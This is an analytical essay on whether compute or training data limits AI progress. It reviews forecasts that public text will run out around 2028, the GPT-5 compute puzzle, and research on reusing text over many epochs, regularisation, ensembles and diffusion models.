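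Commenters on the essay questioned the growth rate of 1.4 times a year. One multiplied the expected growth in chip production by the expected improvement in chips and got 1.56 times a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, making systems cheaper. Nesov replied that removing those margins entirely would save less than three years. The second commenter also thought progress would lag behind compute, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI systems only around 2031 or 2032.

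These objections change the dates by a few years. Whether the slowdown happens at all depends on Nesov's condition about commercial success, and AI companies' revenue has grown a lot since he wrote. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, after growing more than fourfold during 2025. A $140 billion system in 2028 now looks much easier to pay for than it did in 2025.

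A $770 billion system in 2030 would require revenue to keep growing extraordinarily fast. You and Bye calculate, though not as a forecast, that if revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. Either growth slows before then, or AI transforms the economy, in which case Nesov's condition is met. Growth may already be slowing. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, but the reported figures are too imprecise to establish a slowdown.

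Developers may run short of chips before they run short of money. An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that limited supplies of advanced packaging and high-speed memory held back the production of AI chips in 2025. Such shortages can delay an expansion even when a developer has the money for it.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

If compute were a strict limit, a better model should need more of it. GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run very likely took less compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Had OpenAI kept to that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

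Epoch AI attributes the result to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can use the new methods to cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and get about the same performance. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

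OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. A shortage of compute may therefore have been one reason GPT-5 was small.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Capability can therefore rise quickly over a period of that length without much growth in the compute used for the best model's final run. This refutes the simplest version of the compute argument, that each advance requires a larger run.

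OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models, but that does not show that pretraining had stopped working. The blogger tmychow's post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted.

Scaling post-training may also have been a one-time way to improve models with little extra compute. Tripling post-training compute added little to the total when it was about a hundredth of it. Epoch AI's analysis includes an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a rate at which it would match pretraining compute in eight months. After that, a developer that wanted to triple post-training would need extra compute on the scale of its whole training budget. In September 2025, Epoch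 AI therefore expected that the rapid growth could not last much more than a year.

The final training run is also a small part of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes both experiments and final runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's reading of similar reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models.

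Inference matters more for reasoning models, because they compute for longer before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capability could therefore depend on a developer's total compute even when it doesn't depend on the size of the last training run. GPT-5 doesn't settle whether it does, because OpenAI's total compute, the quality of its methods and its models' capability all rose together. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle it either, because steady, rapid growth in compute could still account for much of the progress before the acceleration.

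Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and took first place on the Capabilities Index with a score of 166. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Brockman called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. They were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each about two and a half times as fast as the H100s that Nesov believes OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. Unless the run was much shorter than GPT-4.5's, it used more compute, as Epoch AI had predicted. The number of chips does not show how much of Astra's improvement came from the extra compute.

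## The case that data is the limit

People who think data is the limit accept that developers can keep buying compute. They argue that extra compute helps much less without more text, and that developers' need for text is growing far faster than the supply of human-written text.

### The floor under a fixed supply of text

Scaling laws usually assume unlimited text, and *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats limited data as a separate case. But the 2022 formula can give a first idea of what a shortage would do.

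Suppose a developer has Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, can't get more, and uses each token once. The data term stays at 0.163, and all extra compute has to go into a larger model. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the size term, 0.083, lowering the loss from 1.937 to about 1.85 (1.69 + 0.163). With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the lowest possible loss is about 1.89, but the reduction is still about 0.08.

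The table compares this developer with one that has unlimited text and always splits its compute in the best way, using the published constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with unlimited text | Text used in the unlimited case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.937 | 1.930 | 3 trillion tokens |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.891 | 1.859 | 11 trillion |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.871 | 1.808 | 38 trillion |
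| 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.861 | 1.773 | 133 trillion |

If the amount of training text stays fixed, a thousand times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss to 1.861. A developer with enough text can reach the same loss with about ten times Chinchilla's compute. The real gap is probably wider, because the much larger models trained on the fixed text would tend to overfit.

The last column rises because the best data size grows roughly as the square root of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will need about 2.2 times as much text each year as the year before.

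Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token and need even more training data. Figures on the LessWrong page *On AI Scaling* suggest that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about six times as high for a model that leaves 97 per cent of its parameters idle on each token as for one that uses them all. For the same compute, the best sparse model would therefore have fewer active parameters and train on about 2.4 times (√6) as much text.

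### Chakrabarti's argument

Kushal Chakrabarti builds on this relationship in *The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood* (2025). The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. As readers on the forum Hacker News summarised Chakrabarti's case, a developer that doubles its chips needs 1.41 times as many parameters and tokens to use them well. Developers have already used nearly the whole internet, and "there is no second Internet", so they can make use of more compute only as fast as new data becomes available.

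Under the formula, a developer with fixed text still gains from a larger model, but most of the benefit of adding compute disappears. One reader's conclusion that developers can't add compute at all without adding text is therefore too strong.

Chakrabarti, posting on the forum as kushalc, denied that scaling was dead. He wanted developers to ask which kind of data would help them overcome a particular obstacle, and thought they could produce unlimited amounts of it wherever a computer can check the answers.

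Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that language models work because of the scale of human data, and not just because of computation. In slides for the same work, Rogers quotes Sutton saying in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Compute and training text grew together for years, so a graph of capability against compute alone attributes to compute some of the gains that came from text. If the text stops growing, extrapolating from that graph will overestimate what more compute can do.

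### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much public text people have written and when developers will have used it all. The 2024 revision estimates the text in Google's index by multiplying about 250 billion web pages by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and counting one token for every four bytes. It estimates the text on the whole web, including private platforms, from the number of internet users and the amount each one uploads.

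| Source | Estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, a free public copy of part of the web | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | none given |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | none given |

Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They multiplied the usable amount by three to five because developers can train on the same text more than once. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

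They expected the stock to grow by no more than 10 per cent a year. Training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, judging by about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest sets then held roughly 10 trillion tokens. The models DBRX and Meta's Llama 3 used 12 trillion and 15 trillion. At 2.4-fold growth a year, training sets would go from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion in about four years.

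Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute, which assumed 20 tokens per parameter. They concluded that a single training run would use the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, and would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would use the full stock about a year sooner.

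When demand grows this fast, even a large error in the estimated stock of text only slightly changes when it runs out. Twice the text would last less than a year longer. Adding social media posts and private messages would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would add only a year and a half. It would also seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more doesn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

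Misjudging which text is usable can greatly change the estimate of when data will run out. The original 2022 paper predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* explains that the paper had assumed an even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments found that well-filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, so far more of the web became usable. Llama 3's training set alone was larger than the original estimate of the total stock.

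The 2028 date also assumes that models train on the same data more than once. Without the multiplier for this repetition, 10 to 40 per cent of the indexed web is only about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth, training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2027.

Companies now rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check how close they are to using up the public text. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Developers would still have plenty of public text left at the low end of that range, but at the high end they would already be training on about as many tokens as the effective stock contains. However, a total that high could include repeated, synthetic or non-text data.

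Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get past the shortage by using text more efficiently, learning from other kinds of data and generating new text with models.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Scaling laws assume that new text resembles the text already used. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* asked whether developers had used their best text first. If so, the remaining text is worse, and the laws overstate how much it will help.

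In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia. In a shortage of quality, the data covers the right skills but doesn't show them done well enough, so a developer might need experts to write out step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. In a shortage of coverage, the data doesn't show a skill at all. For example, a training set might contain thousands of finished financial models but nothing about how an analyst builds one.

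The estimates of the text stock measure quantity, with a rough allowance for quality, but not which kinds of knowledge the text covers. A developer could have 400 trillion tokens and still have almost no record of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run.

Data quality has mattered a great deal so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on these combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from across the internet and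 training separate models to pick out the useful parts.

If most of the gain came from finding and selecting better text, further gains could stop, because a developer can only sort through the same web so many times. Patel and Han say they have no active reason to think this is happening. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. They suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text. Better designs also made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

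Davidson judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data are "already somewhat reducing the gains to scaling pre-training". The body of his report gives no measurements of this effect. He argues that progress in 2025 would have been faster if developers had had more good text, although reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the actual pace. This is plausible, since more good text is unlikely to have slowed progress, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The best public check is GPT-4.5, which did at least as well on benchmarks as the trend from Meta's Llama 3 models predicted. If a shortage of text was already reducing OpenAI's gains by early 2025, the effect was probably modest.

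### Whether a shortage would stop AI from speeding up its own development

Davidson writes mainly about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster without needing much new hardware. He accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the start. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data that teaches judgement about research. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't carry over well to new tasks, developers may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job.

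He thinks that once AI systems can do the research, shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it doesn't require a growing supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality would become a bigger problem for an AI system that is already better than human experts. Developers now improve their data by drawing on those experts and on things people have made, such as complex software, but such a system would have to construct better examples itself. Coverage would suffer too, because today's systems learned current techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and a newly invented technique would have none.

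Davidson argues that these handicaps would apply about equally to every stage. Without them, three successive improvements might take 12, 6 and 3 months. If poor data made each one take 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the whole process.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If good data became harder to construct as AI systems moved further beyond human ability, the handicap would grow. In the example, if the second improvement took three times as long as it otherwise would and the third took six times as long, each of the three would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson responds that checking the answer to a hard problem is easier than solving it, so AI systems can keep setting themselves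 harder problems. He also notes that data in many fields has already been approaching the level of the best experts, and that if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the handicap probably grows little.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published earlier in 2026, gives more space to the sceptics. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the magazine that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. AI research depends on skills such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating many projects. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done.

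Reed's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. He expects that even if every employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could add several years to the process. Reed's own essay, *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), goes further and argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence.

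Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning at several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. For example, few people are very good at tricking AI systems into following hidden instructions, and his company needs them to design tasks on that subject. McIntyre knows the business first-hand, but his company benefits if customers believe good tasks are scarce. He was describing current methods and said the situation could change.

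Davidson answers that better learning algorithms would need much less data, as people do. The same algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network it has trained only on chess can't play Go. He therefore expects AI systems to develop an efficient algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it to ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the system would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. He concedes that companies may refuse to share such recordings, since their data often gives them an advantage over competitors.

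This is a good answer where the missing data is a record of work that people do every day, but a weaker one where the data takes a long time to produce. No algorithm can learn from the result of a ten-year drug trial before the trial ends, and Transformer reports that both sides mostly accept such delays. The remaining disagreement is mainly about AI research, where many experiments are quick and the results are easy to record. Davidson's case is strongest there, but it assumes that AI systems will find the efficient algorithm before the lack of data holds them back.

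### Reusing the same text

The strongest objection to the forecasts of a shortage is that training doesn't use text up, so a developer that has trained on the whole web can do so again. Experiments from 2023 suggested that repeating text a few times helps nearly as much as adding new text, at least in small training sets.

If the text needed grows as the square root of compute, and repeated tokens are as useful as new ones, five passes over the same text would support 25 times the compute. That is another two years of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Reuse is a strong objection to arguments that consider only new text, such as Chakrabarti's remark about a second internet. It is a weaker objection to the estimate of 2028, because Villalobos and colleagues had already multiplied the stock of text by three to five to allow for reuse.

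A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* doubted that the 2023 result would hold for today's much larger training sets. The experiments used less than a trillion tokens, whereas a set of tens of trillions may already repeat much of the same information, even if no two pages are identical. Twenty explanations of the same equation may teach a model little more about it than ten do, and descriptions of 10,000 churches may mostly teach it how to describe a church. If so, further passes over the data could lose their value sooner than they did in the experiments.

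Another commenter replied that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, because researchers measured them on real text. On this view, new but unoriginal text keeps lowering the loss with diminishing returns, while exact repetition does worse. The commenter who raised the doubt thought it should be easy to test by training on datasets of different sizes and checking whether the number of useful passes falls as the dataset grows.

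## What repeated training on the same data can replace

Training on the same text again takes as much compute as training on new text of the same length, so experiments with repeated text are the most direct test of whether compute can replace data. For the first few passes, repeated text works almost as well as new text. The model learns less from later passes, and eventually they make it worse, though developers can delay the harm by changing how they train.

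### How repeated text loses its value

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023) trained more than 400 models of up to about 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. Some models went over the same text hundreds of times. In their best-known result, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. In a smaller model, repeating the data for up to about four epochs also made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

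To describe what happens after that, they assumed that a model learns a fixed share of the information in a token each time it sees it, so every repeat leaves less to learn. The value of each pass is then a constant fraction of the value of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives approximately

U′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

R is the number of epochs after the first. U′, the effective data, is the amount of new text that would have lowered the loss as much. The paper estimates the constant R\* at 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. It then replaces U with U′ in the 2022 formula.

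When R is small, U′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones. As R grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero and U′ approaches its upper limit of U(1 + R\*), or 16.4 times the unique text.

The table applies the formula to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, with the constants (B = 1,488 and β = 0.353) that Muennighoff and colleagues used for C4, a collection of web text. The last column gives the data term when every pass uses new text.

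| Epochs | Effective data (trillion tokens) | Data term, repeated text | Data term, new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| 16 | 14.8 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| 64 | 22.6 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| No limit | 23.0 | 0.029 | 0 |

Training for four epochs gives about 96 per cent of the improvement that new text would give. Going from 16 epochs to 64 quadruples the compute but lowers the loss by less than 0.005. The example is much larger than any training run used to fit the formula, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

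Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters in the same way. If a model is larger than the best size for one pass over its text, each added parameter counts for less, with a constant of 5.3, compared with 15.4 for repeated data. Extra parameters therefore lose their value sooner than extra epochs, so the researchers advised developers with limited text to use most of their extra compute on more passes with a smaller model. They tested this advice once at a larger scale, with 25 billion unique tokens. Their recommended model had 27 per cent fewer parameters than the one the 2022 formula recommended, and it reached a lower loss with the same compute.

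### When another pass does harm

In practice, the loss can rise because the model overfits, but the 2023 formula only allows it to level off. Muennighoff and colleagues saw such rises in some of their own runs, including models whose loss began to climb partway through 44 epochs. They removed most of these runs before fitting the formula because better regularisation (training settings that discourage overfitting) would probably have prevented the rise. In a few models, the loss was higher at 200 epochs but lower again after more epochs. Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its examples, is an extreme case of such late improvement.

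Lovelace and colleagues built the harm into the law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the 2022 formula to the runs with a single epoch, used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and measured how far the real loss came out above the prediction. The excess was larger for larger models and smaller when there was more unique text. Their simplest law is

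L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

In the third term, a repeated token counts as much as a new one. The fourth term is a penalty for overfitting, and P is the only new constant. With the usual training settings P is about 0.023, so for a model with as many parameters as unique tokens, the penalty grows by about 0.023 nats with each extra epoch. This law accounts for 95 per cent of the variation among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58 per cent for the 2023 formula. It also fits the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula does.

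A version with four added constants fits better still. In that version, the penalty rises as R^1.68, so doubling the extra epochs roughly triples it. The next table uses the fitted constants for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 1.051 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
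| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

Repetition helps a great deal up to eight epochs. Doubling the compute again to reach 16 raises the loss by 0.20.

More recent measurements show an effect in the same direction but with a different steepness. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared every run on repeated text with the same model trained once on an equal amount of new text. The extra loss depended on almost the same quantity, R·N/U, but rose nearly in proportion to it (an exponent of 1.07). The two studies used different optimisers (the procedures that update a model's parameters), which may explain some of the difference.

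Chai and Xiong also measured the value of a repeated token without assuming a formula for how it decays, by looking up how much new text would have given the same model the same loss. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half at four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the 2023 formula rules out.

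So far, these experiments give no sign that the number of useful passes falls as a text collection grows, which might happen because so much of a large collection is redundant. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for a model of fixed size, the loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs at every corpus size tested. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the best number of epochs for a small model was 59, whether or not they first removed duplicated passages from its text. However, Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses its value faster when repeated. All these collections were also thousands of times smaller than the ones companies use.

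### Larger models or more epochs

Lovelace and colleagues tested three laws in practice. For a given amount of text and compute, they used each law to predict the best model size and number of epochs, then trained those models. The table gives each model's perplexity, where lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
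| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 2022 formula | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Muennighoff | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Lovelace | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 2022 formula | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Muennighoff | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Lovelace | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 2022 formula | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
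| | | Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The new law gave the best result each time, and its models also did best on average across 19 language tasks. With 500 million tokens, a developer that followed either older law would have ended up with a worse model after doubling its compute. The extra compute lowered the loss only for the largest model, which was trained for just three epochs.

This is the opposite of the 2023 advice. Lovelace and colleagues trace the reversal to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used in the single-epoch part of their formula, which came from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, not their own. Both groups trained on C4, but they prepared the text differently and used different code. The borrowed constants explain only 71 per cent of the variation in the 2023 study's single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99 per cent. With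 the refitted constants, the figure of 5.3 for extra parameters rises to about 3,300, so extra parameters lose almost none of their value. The 2023 formula then also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

The reanalysis is convincing about the formula, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model did better in the 2023 test, which used 25 billion tokens. The tests in the table used at most 500 million.

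Chai and Xiong's estimate falls between the two positions. They estimate that a developer with fixed text should increase model size and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute, until the loss stops falling. With 500 million unique tokens, that happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. This run takes about 40 times the compute of the best single pass over the same text. At fivefold growth a year, leading developers increase their compute by that much in a little over two years. Beyond that point, Chai and Xiong predict that more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it between model size and epochs. The prediction covers only the sizes they mapped, up to 361 million parameters. The result for the 2.2-billion-parameter model in the table suggests that a much larger model can still do better.

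Reports have also conflicted on whether repetition hurts large models more than small ones. Chai and Xiong show that this depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. If every model gets the same text, the best number of epochs falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, because the larger model has less unique text per parameter. The best number hardly changes if the text grows in proportion to the model.

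However, a larger model can need fewer passes without ending up worse. In one experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), models were trained on 200 million unique tokens. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each. When they changed the regularisation, every increase in size lowered the loss.

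### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues changed weight decay more than any other setting. Weight decay pulls every parameter a little towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder to maintain the large parameters needed for patterns that help with only a few training examples. Developers commonly use a value of 0.1, which goes back to GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much.

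Lovelace and colleagues can measure the benefit of stronger weight decay because their law captures the effect of overfitting in the constant P. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.007, while switching to a more heavily filtered collection of training text changed P by only 5 per cent. However, strong weight decay raised the loss of models that saw their text only once, so it helps only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to its text. With 500 million unique tokens, the usual setting and the stronger one did about equally well at 10^19 FLOP. Tripling the compute improved perplexity from 18.52 to 18.16 with the usual setting and from 18.75 to 16.63 with the stronger one.

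Stronger weight decay also changed the best way to use the compute. At 10^19 FLOP and 250 million tokens, the law's predicted optimum was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs under ordinary weight decay, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs under strong weight decay. The smaller model reached a perplexity of 20.34, much better than the larger model's 23.13. So the advice to prefer larger models and fewer epochs partly reflects weak regularisation.

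Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but limited text. For each model size, they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together. With 200 million tokens, the loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43. The best model with standard settings reached 3.75.

Next they trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The researchers cite earlier theoretical work that offers a possible explanation. Several clues may lead to the same correct prediction, and a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks happen to learn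 different ones. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* supports the finding at equal compute, with four models together beating a single model of twice the width by 0.16 nats.

To express these gains as data, Kim and colleagues calculated how much more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data equivalent at that loss | Data equivalent of the best model or ensemble trained |
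| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Tuned regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Tuned regularisation and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The third column is extrapolated to infinitely large models and, in the bottom row, to infinitely many of them. The last column is more reliable because it describes models that exist. The best ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Based on the paper's settings, each model made about 16 passes over the text, so the ensemble took roughly 10,000 times the compute of a single pass with a model of the usual size for 200 million tokens.

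An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. To reduce that compute, the researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the generated and original text. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

The researchers repeated the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As the amount of data increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate under all three methods, so they predict that the gains will persist with larger datasets. They describe this analysis as preliminary.

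Models with lower loss also scored higher on tests of ability. The best ensemble outscored the best standard model by 9 per cent on average on three fairly easy question sets. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model that used all 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison favours their method, because the model with 73 billion tokens kept its original training settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between updates, had alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

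### Diffusion models and masked inputs

Some researchers have proposed using diffusion language models when training text runs short. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, which means it predicts each token from the ones before it. Developers train a diffusion model by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and having the model predict them from the rest. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating a passage gives the model a new prediction problem. Two groups reported in 2025 that diffusion models reached a lower loss than autoregressive ones after many passes over a fixed set of text.

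Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the earlier comparisons had used too little weight decay. They trained both kinds of model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model again did better than the autoregressive model. Strong weight decay helped both, but it helped the autoregressive model so much more that the gap disappeared. Results were similar at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

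The bottom row doesn't show that the autoregressive model is better, because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, which may be below 3.48. The researchers had also tuned the strong weight decay on autoregressive models and reused it for diffusion. The result still undercuts the claim that developers short of text need to switch to diffusion models, at least for collections this small.

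Hiding tokens still helped. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each passage twice, once unchanged and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses. They call this masked-input regularisation. Each training step takes more compute, but the finished model works exactly like an ordinary one. When added to strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain grew from about 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Most of the gain came where the preceding text was unusual, such as when it contained rare names or a mixture of alphabets.

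The researchers use their own scaling law, SoftQ, to estimate that a developer without the method would need about 1.3 times as much unique text to match it. The evidence from tests of ability is weaker. With masking, the largest model did better on six of eight measures, and its biggest gain was ten points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. But without masking it had scored 45 per cent on BoolQ, less than it would have got by guessing, so the gain is weak evidence of better reading. Most of the other differences were within the margin of error.

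### The exchange rate

With ordinary training settings, a second pass over text is worth nearly as much as new text, and repeated tokens keep at least half their value, on average, for four to ten epochs. By then, the developer has gained as much as it would from about three to six times its unique text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed roughly the same gain from repetition, so the newer measurements support their estimate that developers will use up the stock of public text around 2028, rather than a later date.

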